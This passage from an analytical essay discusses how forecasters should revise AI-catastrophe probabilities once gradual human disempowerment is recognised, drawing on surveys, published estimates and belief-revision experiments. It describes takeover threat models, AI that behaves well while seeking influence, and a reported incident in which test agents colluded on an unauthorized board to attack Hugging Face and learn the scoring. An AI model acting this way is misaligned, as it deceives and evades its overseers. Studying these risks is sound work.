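The forecaster's old credence in N was 0.75. If she thinks there is a 13.3 percent chance of gradual disempowerment once the world has avoided takeover and misuse, G gets 0.75 × 0.133 = 0.10. All of this comes from N, so S and M stay the same and her total risk rises to 0.35. Similarly, someone who dies in a car crash at 40 can't die of a slow disease at 80, so discovering the disease doesn't change the chance of dying in the crash.

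The model also makes G depend on her optimism. A pessimist who gave N only 0.20 and agreed about the 13.3 percent would give G less than 0.03. Mowshowitz would presumably use a much higher figure than 13.3 percent, since he regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline. With an invented figure of 60 percent, the forecaster would give G 0.45 and her total risk would be 0.70. Under targeted transfer, G would be capped at 0.20.

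Mowshowitz warns, though, that "gradual" may mean only a few years, and that people could pass the point of no return even sooner. So in some futures, people might lose their influence before a takeover that would otherwise have happened. But even if every takeover she feared would have come too late, and the chance of gradual disempowerment was also 13.3 percent in those futures, S would fall by only 0.027.

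The more important assumption, and a reasonable guess, is that the forecaster used to count these futures as good ones. In relative disempowerment the economy grows and crime falls, which is much like what people hoped for from AI. If she had checked her imagined futures for coups and bioweapons, she would have found neither in these. *Dimensional Characterization* notes that gradual loss of control is hard to prevent at the source because it starts from AI systems with general abilities, which are largely desirable.

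### Misalignment and power in a few hands

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the gradual path is not an important risk of its own, and that it is most convincing when it involves misaligned AI or concentrated power. The post considers the economy, culture and the state, and concludes that some people would probably keep their power in each.

People who own companies and land will still own them when wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is quick to build more computers, and governments can tax anything they earn beyond that. People with money will also decide what culture AI systems produce, since they are the customers. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment has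 worked, truthful AI advisers will tell them where things are heading, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement.

Against the point about ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Mowshowitz has a different answer. He expects many AI systems to act without any owner in control, because people who leave their systems alone will do better than people who supervise them. The post's author counters that an owner can let an AI system make money unsupervised and still keep the money. This seems right about legal ownership, but it is less reassuring about influence, because a shareholder who can't follow what her companies are doing may be rich and still have no influence over them.

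The post's author guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The forecaster's S and M together come to 0.25, so by this guess about 0.025 of her credence in G covers futures outside S and M, and she would take that from N. The other 0.075 covers futures already counted in S or M. If she takes it from them in proportion, S ends up at 0.14, M at 0.035 and N at 0.725, and her total risk is 0.275. She could also leave the 0.075 in S and M and give G only 0.025. Her total would still be 0.275, so she and the post's author could disagree about which futures to call G and still agree on the total risk.

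This reasoning has a gap, because the post is mainly about causes, while the forecaster's list consists of outcomes. A slow catastrophe may depend on misaligned AI even if her list never included it as a sudden takeover. In the post's most sympathetic version of the gradual path, for example, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival power blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for different customers. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term problems, so companies sell those. Many people come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects. The people who object use AI less and end up controlling less of the economy.

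The AI systems in this world are misaligned, but they don't seize power. The forecaster's 0.20 already included this future if it stood for "misaligned AI ruins the future". If it stood for a coup by AI systems, she probably counted this future in N, along with everything else that lacked a coup. The same question comes up for M, because her old entry included power grabs by people, while the post describes elites who become dominant by letting markets and competition run their course, without anyone illegally seizing power.

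The post's author also doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long. Companies would have millions of very capable AI systems working on alignment, and these would probably fix the remaining problems if they were aligned well enough to do the work honestly. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage it, the result would be the familiar scenario of AI seeking power. The author does allow a third possibility, in which the systems neither help much nor hide anything. To the extent that this argument is right, the forecaster should lower G itself, because many futures that start on the gradual path would end in N or S.

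### Resistance and the size of the new credence

Jedlička's objection that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance applies to Kasirzadeh as well as to Kulveit and colleagues, and it would make G small whichever outcomes it draws on. He points out that new technology has often met organized opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. American film and television writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

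He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Disempowerment in one of these places might not spread to the others, in which case it wouldn't be the global and permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

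His own examples only partly support him, since he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The state that sent soldiers against them also still needed people as workers and soldiers, an advantage that later protesters might lack. Strikes work when the employer can't do without the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what AI can replace, resistance has a good chance of working early on but a poor one later. Mowshowitz thinks people will fail even at the start. He asks how people who can't agree to pause the development of AI will agree to stop using it. The post is more hopeful, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and in the extreme case everyone would have a strong incentive to solve it.

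If the critics persuade the forecaster to give G only 0.02, her total risk hardly depends on which outcomes that 0.02 comes from. But she should be careful about where she puts the probability she no longer gives G. Jedlička expects backlash, conflict and perhaps revolution, which is no calmer than the future Kulveit and colleagues expect. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a revolt interrupts them. If she lowers G because she expects a violent uprising, she should ask whether that outcome really belongs under "no AI catastrophe."

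### Whether the gradual path changes the odds of takeover

So far the forecaster has only sorted futures into categories. Thinking about the gradual path could also change how likely she thinks a sudden takeover is relative to a good outcome, just as the surprise party changed how likely an affair was relative to a friendship. There are arguments for raising S and for lowering it.

One argument would raise the probability of a takeover. If AI systems already run companies, armies and ministries, a system that wants to seize power faces fewer obstacles. For example, soldiers who might have refused to take part in a coup have been replaced. Someone who had imagined a takeover starting from today's world, with people in nearly every important job, may decide that she underestimated its probability. Jedlička, who has doubts about the gradual scenarios, accepts that takeover attempts could happen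 alongside other developments. On the other hand, an AI system has less reason to seize what people are already handing over. To avoid counting the same future twice, she also needs to put a takeover under G if people had already lost their influence, and under S only if it came earlier.

The argument for lowering S is that some of her evidence for takeover may support the gradual path equally well. Perhaps she noticed companies handing control of money and infrastructure to AI systems faster than anyone could check them, and took this as a sign of a coming takeover. She now sees that she would expect the same thing if people were gradually losing their influence.

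An example with invented odds shows how much difference this makes. Before she noticed the evidence, she thought a takeover was one eighth as likely as everything else, which is odds of 1 to 8. She judged the evidence twice as likely if a takeover was coming, so the odds became 2 to 8 and her credence in takeover became 0.20. She now realizes that about 0.53 of the 8 parts were gradual futures, in which the evidence was also twice as likely. Those parts double to 1.05, leaving 7.47 for everything else and making the total 10.53. Her credence in takeover (S) therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.19, and her credence in the gradual path (G) is 0.10.

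So S falls by only 0.01. Stronger evidence would lower it a little more, but never by much. If r is how many times more likely the evidence is on the gradual path than in the futures that remain in N, her new credence in takeover is

P+(S) = 0.20 × (1 − 0.10 × (1 − 1/r))

This gives an S of 0.19 when r is 2 and about 0.18 when r is 10. However large r gets, S never drops below 0.18, its value under proportional shrinkage. Evidence that favours G lowers the probability of every other outcome, and takeover loses nothing extra for having relied on the same evidence. The party was different because it would have explained the visit while leaving the two people friends. To lower S to 0.10, as in targeted transfer, the forecaster needs another reason, such as having used takeover as a stand-in for every way that AI could end up in charge.

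The upward effect could easily be larger. Suppose she also moves another 0.02 from N to S because she thinks the handover of decisions would make an early takeover easier. S is then 0.21, slightly higher than before she had heard of gradual disempowerment. Its source share is −0.1 because S has gained probability, and more has to come from N than under any of the simple methods. Her total risk is about 0.36.

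### A mixed case

The forecaster probably can't fully accept any one of these accounts. She might judge that in 2024 she would have classed 60% of the gradual futures as good, 30% as takeover, because misaligned AI ends up in control, and 10% as misuse, because a few people end up with all the power. The source shares are then 0.3 for S, 0.1 for M and 0.6 for N. With G at 0.10, she takes 0.03 from S, 0.01 from M and 0.06 from N.

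| | Source shares of S, M and N | S | M | N | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing model | 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mostly misalignment or concentrated power | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Mixed case | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Proportional shrinkage | 0.2, 0.05, 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The mixed shares are invented, but they are close to the 0.3, 0.075 and 0.625 she would get by giving equal weight to the timing model and to the view that most of the gradual path was already in S or M.

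She doesn't need to be precise about the shares. Each tenth of G that she takes from S instead of N lowers her total risk by 0.01, so whether N supplies 40 percent of G or 80 percent changes the total by only 0.04. Doubling G to 0.20 with the mixed shares would change it more, raising it from 0.31 to 0.37. If she has limited time to think about gradual disempowerment, she should probably spend more of it on whether people would resist, and whether they would succeed, than on the shares.

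The shares matter more for S. The probability of takeover is 0.20 in the timing model and 0.14 if most of the gradual path was already in S or M. Someone who funds work on preventing takeovers might care about that difference, although targeted transfer would lower the probability further, to 0.10.

### When proportional shrinkage would be right

The mixed case gives a total of 0.31, close to the 0.325 from proportional shrinkage, but this is partly a coincidence. Proportional shrinkage would take credence from the right outcomes only if one of two things were true of the futures the forecaster had overlooked.

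The first possibility is that she had spread the gradual futures over her old outcomes in proportion to her credences, with 20 percent under S, 5 percent under M and 75 percent under N, so that a tenth of the futures under each heading were gradual. Kulveit and colleagues give no reason to expect this. Most of what they describe looks like N in its early stages, and the cases that look most like S depend on misaligned AI. A proportional split would make sense if the gradual path usually finished before anything else could happen. People would then have a 10 percent chance of losing their influence first, whatever the future would otherwise have held, and every old outcome would lose a tenth of its credence. This is the timing model in reverse. It requires takeovers and power grabs to come late, but people who fear them often expect them to come early and fast.

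The gradual futures may instead have been outside all three outcomes, as they were if N meant "humans stay in control and fare well". This possibility fits how researchers listed dangers before 2025. Kulveit and colleagues say most discussions of AI risk had focused on deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover, and they present their scenario as an alternative. The possibility fits less well if the forecaster estimated the dangers she could name and gave N the remainder, because N then included whatever she forgot.

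Proportional shrinkage can still be a decent approximation for someone who started out optimistic and doesn't know where her overlooked futures were, because it takes most of G from N, as the arguments about timing would. It works less well for a pessimist. If she had S at 0.70, M at 0.10 and N at 0.20, proportional shrinkage raises her total risk from 0.80 to 0.82, while the mixed shares raise it to 0.86. She might answer that someone so worried about takeover would have seen one in almost any bad future, including the gradual ones, so her own share for S should be well above 0.3. Shares of 0.7 for S, 0.1 for M and 0.2 for N would give the same result as proportional shrinkage, but she would now have a reason for using them.

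## What researchers had written and estimated before and after 2025

The rules for awareness growth apply only to people for whom gradual disempowerment (G) was a new idea. Someone who already gave G some credence before January 2025 got a name for it and some new arguments from Kulveit and colleagues. If the arguments persuaded her, she should update on them as ordinary evidence. If not, her credences can stay where they were. It therefore helps to know who already had the idea before comparing real estimates from before and after 2025.

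### Earlier descriptions of the slow path

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, described a version of gradual disempowerment in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the stereotype of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone was probably wrong, and offered a two-part account instead.

In Part I of Christiano's account, machine learning gets very good at goals that people can measure, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and much less good at goals like helping Bob work out whether he should. Police forces learn to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors grow rich on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed something. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls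 this "going out with a whimper". In Part II, training also produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures among automated systems, and people can't recover. He calls this "going out with a bang". He adds that none of his concerns are new.

Part I is very close to gradual disempowerment, but Christiano presents both parts as what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if that problem were solved. A reader of the 2019 essay therefore already knew about much of G, but may not have considered the version in which AI systems try to do what their operators want.

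Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, came closer to that version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means many AI systems and companies share power and none of them causes the disaster alone. In his main story, software companies sell an assistant that does a manager's job. Firms that use it outcompete firms that don't, and the automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realize the firms aren't working for them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

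Critch tells the story three ways. In one, firms automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In the third, the banks automate too instead of being left behind. All three end the same way, which is his point. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead and the group keeps going if one person wanders off. He also credits earlier writers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" that runs without humans. So the basic idea was about nine years old when Kulveit and colleagues named it.

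In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimates a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out as a result. He estimates a further 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to AI afterwards and die out through pollution, depleted resources or war, which leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. He thinks obedient AI would not prevent the slower extinction, because it would also obey the 1 to 10 percent of people who would accept the end of humanity in pursuit of other goals.

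In a comment on the post, he explains that he counts any extinction from a loss-of-control event towards the 35 percent and only cases without such an event towards the slow path, as in the previous section's timing model. On his numbers, the chance of the slow catastrophe if the fast one is avoided is 0.50/0.65, or 77 percent. If the forecaster kept her 0.20 for sudden takeover (S) and 0.05 for misuse (M), and applied his 77 percent to the remaining 0.75, G would be 0.58 and her total risk 0.83.

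Critch wrote the post partly because he thought the effective altruism community, which has long worked on AI risk, was not taking the slow path seriously enough. This makes it harder to say who was aware of that path. Someone who read Critch in 2021 but didn't think of his story when she wrote down her probabilities in 2024 may not have been aware of it in Steele and Stefánsson's sense.

### A survey that already included it

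*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the best evidence of which scenarios specialists were considering. Of the 135 researchers invited in August 2020 from leading AI safety and governance organizations, 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was, with a further option for "other scenarios".

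| Scenario | Description, in short | Mean answer | Nearest outcome on the forecaster's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% | Sudden takeover (S) |
| Christiano's Part II | Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 16% | Sudden takeover (S) |
| Christiano's Part I | AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% | Gradual disempowerment (G) |
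| War | People cause the catastrophe in a war that AI made worse | 26%, together with misuse | Human misuse (M) |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI outside such a war | see above | Human misuse (M) |
| Other scenarios | Anything else | 25% | none |

For these 75 people, the slow path was already a separate entry more than four years before it got its present name, so their awareness can hardly have expanded in 2025. At most it was refined, for instance if someone split "other scenarios" to add a version with obedient AI. If the 2025 paper convinced one of them that the slow path was more likely than she had thought, that was ordinary learning, and reverse Bayesianism does not apply.

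These respondents' estimates also left room for G. Suppose one of them put the total risk of AI catastrophe at 0.25, like the forecaster, and divided it according to the means. Part I would get 0.045 and "other scenarios" about 0.06. She could then give G 0.10 without taking anything from takeover or from no AI catastrophe (N), though this would leave almost nothing for "other scenarios".

Respondents' estimates varied widely around the means. A quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70 percent or higher. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

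One result is a possible but doubtful test of the three methods. Almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which means many respondents had been through an earlier round of awareness growth. Sixty-nine percent of all respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, without finding a fast takeover any less plausible in itself.

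Nearly every method predicts a drop, so a drop is weak evidence for any one of them. If respondents had in mind the chance of "Superintelligence" *given* a catastrophe, any new kind of catastrophe lowers it, even one that takes all its credence from N. If they meant the unconditional chance, proportional shrinkage and targeted transfer both lower it, and only transfer from N alone does not. Nobody asked respondents how much they had lowered it or how their credence in a good outcome had changed. They were also recalling beliefs from years earlier, and had learned a lot about AI since.

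The slow path is more likely to be new to people outside the field. In September 2026, a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher drew over 110 million views and made p(doom) a public topic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed experts' fears that people will use AI as a weapon, that AI systems will evade shutdown, and that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can follow, but the list did not include the slow path. A reader who based her first estimate on that list and heard of gradual disempowerment in October would be in much the same position as the forecaster.

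### What a question covers

Most published estimates come from a single question, and how a newly recognized scenario should change the answer depends on the question's wording. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

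The question's wording covers gradual disempowerment (G), provided that the loss is permanent and severe. Anyone who took the question literally was therefore including G in her estimate, even if she had never thought of it. When she does think of it, she is dividing up a possibility she had already counted, so under Bradley's version of the rule her total stays the same. But many people probably answer by adding up the disasters they can imagine. Those who left G out by accident should raise their answer. If the median rose from 5 to 7 percent in a later survey, it would be hard to tell whether respondents had changed their minds or had only now noticed what the question covered.

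Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. AI Impacts asked a different group a narrower question, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Every case that fits the narrower question also fits the broader one, so the narrower one can't be more probable. Yet its median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. Another group answered the broader question for the next 100 years only, and its median was also 5 percent. Mentioning a particular route to catastrophe may have moved the median by as much as any revision one would hope to detect.

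By 2023, some of these researchers had evidently also come across parts of the gradual path, but nobody had asked them to put the parts together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios. One was near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless. Another was AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions. More than 30 percent of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern, but both came near the bottom when ranked by extreme concern, well below deepfakes and manipulation of public opinion.

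AI Impacts ran a newer round of this survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Searches in early December 2026 found no published results. The results would be very useful, but they will only show what respondents thought before January 2025.

Other estimates cover only takeover. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22 percent probability to an AI takeover and 46 percent to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Since he thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within the same ten years, that left about 24 points for bad futures without a takeover. Some of those points may have been for a gradual loss of influence, which he had written about, but he didn't break the figure down. He warned that his numbers were rough, and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another.

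"Takeover" can also refer to a gradual process. A 2021 classification of AI takeover scenarios defined takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. It counted Christiano's Part I and Critch's automated firms as slow takeovers. Anyone who used the word in that sense already had most of G in her takeover estimate. If she now uses it only for sudden takeovers, she should make something like the targeted transfer.

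The forecaster's answers to four kinds of question show how much depends on the wording. For the third row, suppose she thinks that half of all takeovers and half of all misuse catastrophes would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and that gradual disempowerment would not. (This assumption is invented, like her credences.)

| Question | Before | Proportional shrinkage | Targeted transfer | Transfer from N alone |
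|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a sudden takeover? | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| How likely is extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by any route? | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| How likely is it that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity? | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| If there is an AI catastrophe, how likely is it to be a sudden takeover? | 80% | 55% | 40% | 57% |

With targeted transfer, the third answer falls by 40 percent. Someone who tracked only that question would think the forecaster had become much calmer about AI, although her estimate of total risk hadn't changed. The answer to the last question, the kind Clarke and colleagues asked, is nearly the same under proportional shrinkage as under transfer from N alone. Working out her source shares requires her answers to the first two questions and her credence in G, both before and after.

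### Estimates since January 2025

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, has given one of the higher estimates. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), recorded that August, he put the probability of doom, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent by 2100. The figure covers doom by any route, not only gradual disempowerment. He was less sure about some steps in the gradual path, and said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

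In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Of those who replied, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields agreed to share their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The published results have no breakdown by pathway.

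The respondents' comments suggest that they weren't all answering the same question. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, which would exclude some futures that Kulveit and colleagues might include. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, though not necessarily bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

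The organizers asked where more resources should go, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeovers by humans using AI got the strongest support, averaging 0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The negative average is weak evidence that these experts have become less worried about AI takeover, because people can think a danger is the largest and still believe it already gets enough resources. It also came mostly from respondents who expected human-level AI to take longer.

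The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much narrower question for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. A gradual loss of influence without deaths on that scale would not count.

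Another of the institute's questions bears on the political part of gradual disempowerment. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this sort of outcome from states that no longer need their citizens. But it could also result from an ordinary power grab, and authoritarian governments are still run by humans.

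Some people rank the gradual path above takeover, as Critch already did in 2024. A forum commenter, arguing with a sceptic about the 2025 paper, gave about 40 percent to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, 20 percent to AI systems that scheme against people, and perhaps 10 percent to a direct takeover once people had taken precautions. His 40 percent includes a lot that the forecaster would count as misuse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the gradual path as unimportant on its own but also takes concentrated power seriously, so its position may be closer to the commenter's than their figures suggest. By contrast, one AI safety researcher, replying to comments on the February survey, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent.

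The table sets out what the main estimates cover.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Estimate | Includes a slow loss of influence that kills few people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) | Yes |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | Only if AI systems end up in charge |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction after gradually ceding control | 50% | No |
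| Duvenaud, 2025 | Destruction of much of what humanity values, by 2100 | 70–80% | Probably |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) | Yes, for most respondents |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10 percent of people, by 2100 | 2% or 10% (medians), depending on the speed of progress | No |

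Individual estimates in the news are also hard to compare. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, that Geoffrey Hinton has given AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The first two figures would include gradual disempowerment only if it ended in extinction, while Amodei's could include almost any version of it.

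These estimates show that many informed people take the total risk seriously, and that a few attribute most of it to gradual disempowerment. They can't show which outcomes anyone came to consider less likely after recognizing that risk, because that requires estimates from the same person before and after.

### Why the before and after can't be compared

Searches in early December 2026 found no panel that had asked the same people for the probability of each scenario both before and after January 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, but its published questions about catastrophe are about deaths, not how control is lost.

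The closest evidence is a small survey from a Harvard book talk in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers to the AI Impacts question before and after the talk, with the added assumption that AI companies go largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

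Newcomers plausibly moved most because the arguments were new to them. But Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and the audience had chosen to attend his talk about superintelligence wiping out humanity. They may have felt some pressure to agree afterwards. Kestin and Soares asked only for a total, so the answers don't show whether anyone's credence moved from one scenario to another.

A proper panel would face a harder problem, because much else has happened since January 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, rather than to seize power. Still, the attack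 is new evidence about whether AI systems will coordinate against their operators' wishes, and it will have made many people more worried about takeover.

This kind of evidence can completely hide the effect of awareness growth. Suppose the forecaster made the targeted transfer in 2025, so that S was 0.10, M 0.05, N 0.75 and G 0.10. After the incidents, she judges that they were 2.25 times as likely if a takeover is coming as on any of her other outcomes (this number is also invented). Conditionalization then gives 0.20 for S, 0.044 for M, 0.667 for N and 0.089 for G. Anyone who compared her answers from 2024 and late 2026 would see that her credence in takeover (S) was the same and her credence in no catastrophe (N) had dropped by 0.083. They would conclude that her credence in G had come almost entirely from N, when she had taken all of it from S.

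Faster progress has a similar effect on every kind of risk. The institute's median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If someone accepted both estimates, treated slow progress as the only alternative, and raised her probability of rapid progress from 20 to 80 percent, her overall estimate of catastrophe would rise from 3.6 to 8.4 percent without her having thought of any new scenario. Axios notes that in a single year AI has made huge gains in autonomy, in hacking and in speeding up AI research.

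Average estimates also change without any particular discovery. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 how likely human-level AI was to have an extremely bad effect in the long run. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent in about a year. The questions were nearly identical, but different people answered each time. A change of that size between 2024 and 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that recognizing gradual disempowerment had changed researchers' estimates.

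Awareness growth can't explain any change in Christiano's views since 2019, because he had described both paths by then. In September 2026, according to Axios, he joined OpenAI's board and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. In November, Forbes Australia reported that he had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This is one person's view, and "high" isn't a number that can be compared with his 22 percent from 2023. If his estimate has risen, though, the reason must be something he has learned about AI or a change in how he weighs what he already knew. A forecaster who first heard of the gradual path in 2025 has been learning the same things about AI at the same time, so she can't easily tell how much of the change in her estimates is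 due to them and how much to hearing of that path.

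## Experiments on how people revise probabilities for new possibilities

When probability estimates change between years, the change reflects both the new possibilities people noticed and everything else they learned. Laboratory experimenters can control when a new possibility appears, keep out other news, and compare people's answers with the truth. But the possibilities they use are lottery prizes, coloured marbles and reasons why a car won't start, which are unlike AI risk scenarios.

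### A prize nobody had seen

*Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2021) tested the rule directly. In the first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched an assistant draw 20 balls from an urn, putting each one back. Every ball carried a prize of 80 or 190 tokens, with a token worth five cents. The urn held 24 balls with the 80-token prize and 36 with the 190-token prize, but the students didn't know this. They then estimated the probability of each prize from the draws.

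Next, the experimenters brought out a second urn they had kept hidden. They showed the students one ball from it, with a new prize of 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. They then emptied it into the first urn, without telling the students that the second urn had held 15 balls. The students then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

The students earned most, on average, by answering honestly. If the computer picked an estimate for payment, it compared that estimate with a random number between 0 and 1. If the estimate was at least as high as the random number, the student's chance of winning the prize equalled the true proportion she had been asked to estimate. Otherwise, her chance equalled the random number. Suppose she believes that 60 percent of the balls carry 190 tokens but reports 0.8. If the random number is 0.7, she gets what she believes is a 60 percent chance,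 whereas an honest answer would have given her 70 percent.

It is hard to surprise people without lying to them, so the experimenters used two versions of the experiment. In one, they told students that the urn contained "two and only two prizes" and didn't mention that the urn's contents might change, but they based the first payment on the original urn. In the other, they warned students that new balls might be added and based every payment on the changed urn.

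The added balls reduced the true proportions of the old prizes from 40 and 60 percent to 32 and 48 percent, so their ratio stayed at 2 to 3. Anyone who got this exactly right would have taken 40 percent of the new prize's probability from the 80-token prize. The groups came close on average:

| Group | Average fall for 80 tokens | Average fall for 190 tokens | Source share of 80 tokens | Students who kept the ratio exactly | Bayes factor |
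|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, new prize of 15 | 0.101 | 0.130 | 44% | 23 of 75 | 14.8 |
| No warning, new prize of 375 | 0.102 | 0.125 | 45% | 12 of 75 | 6.6 |
| Warning, new prize of 15 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 42% | 23 of 93 | 9.7 |
| Warning, new prize of 375 | 0.075 | 0.108 | 41% | 10 of 100 | 16.4 |

(The Bayes factor shows how many times more probable the data are if the average ratio stayed the same than if it changed. Becker and colleagues count anything above 3 as strong evidence for no change.)

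Individual students varied a lot around the averages. Only 68 of the 343 students in the comparison kept the ratio exactly, and six of those hadn't changed any estimate. In the last group, 61 students moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, too uneven a split to attribute to chance, although most of the changes were tiny. Rounding may explain many of them. A student who starts at 0.40 and 0.60 and gives the new prize 0.15 should move to 0.34 and 0.51, so she breaks the rule if she rounds to 0.35 and 0.50. The results support the claim that people stay near the rule on average, but they don't show that most individuals follow it.

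In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick drew a marble 30 times from each of four virtual urns. They knew that every urn held 100 marbles but not which colours. After each draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour they had seen and of all other colours combined. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between familiar colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests, and in seven of them the Bayes factor was above 3.

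When a third colour appeared in the last urn, 78 of 173 students kept the ratio between the first two exactly, 44 of them by leaving both estimates unchanged. If those 44 students' numbers still added up to 100, they took the new colour's share entirely from "other", which would fit de Canson's account of awareness growth. A button on the screen filled in their previous estimates, so they may also just have been saving effort.

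### When the old balls stay in the urn

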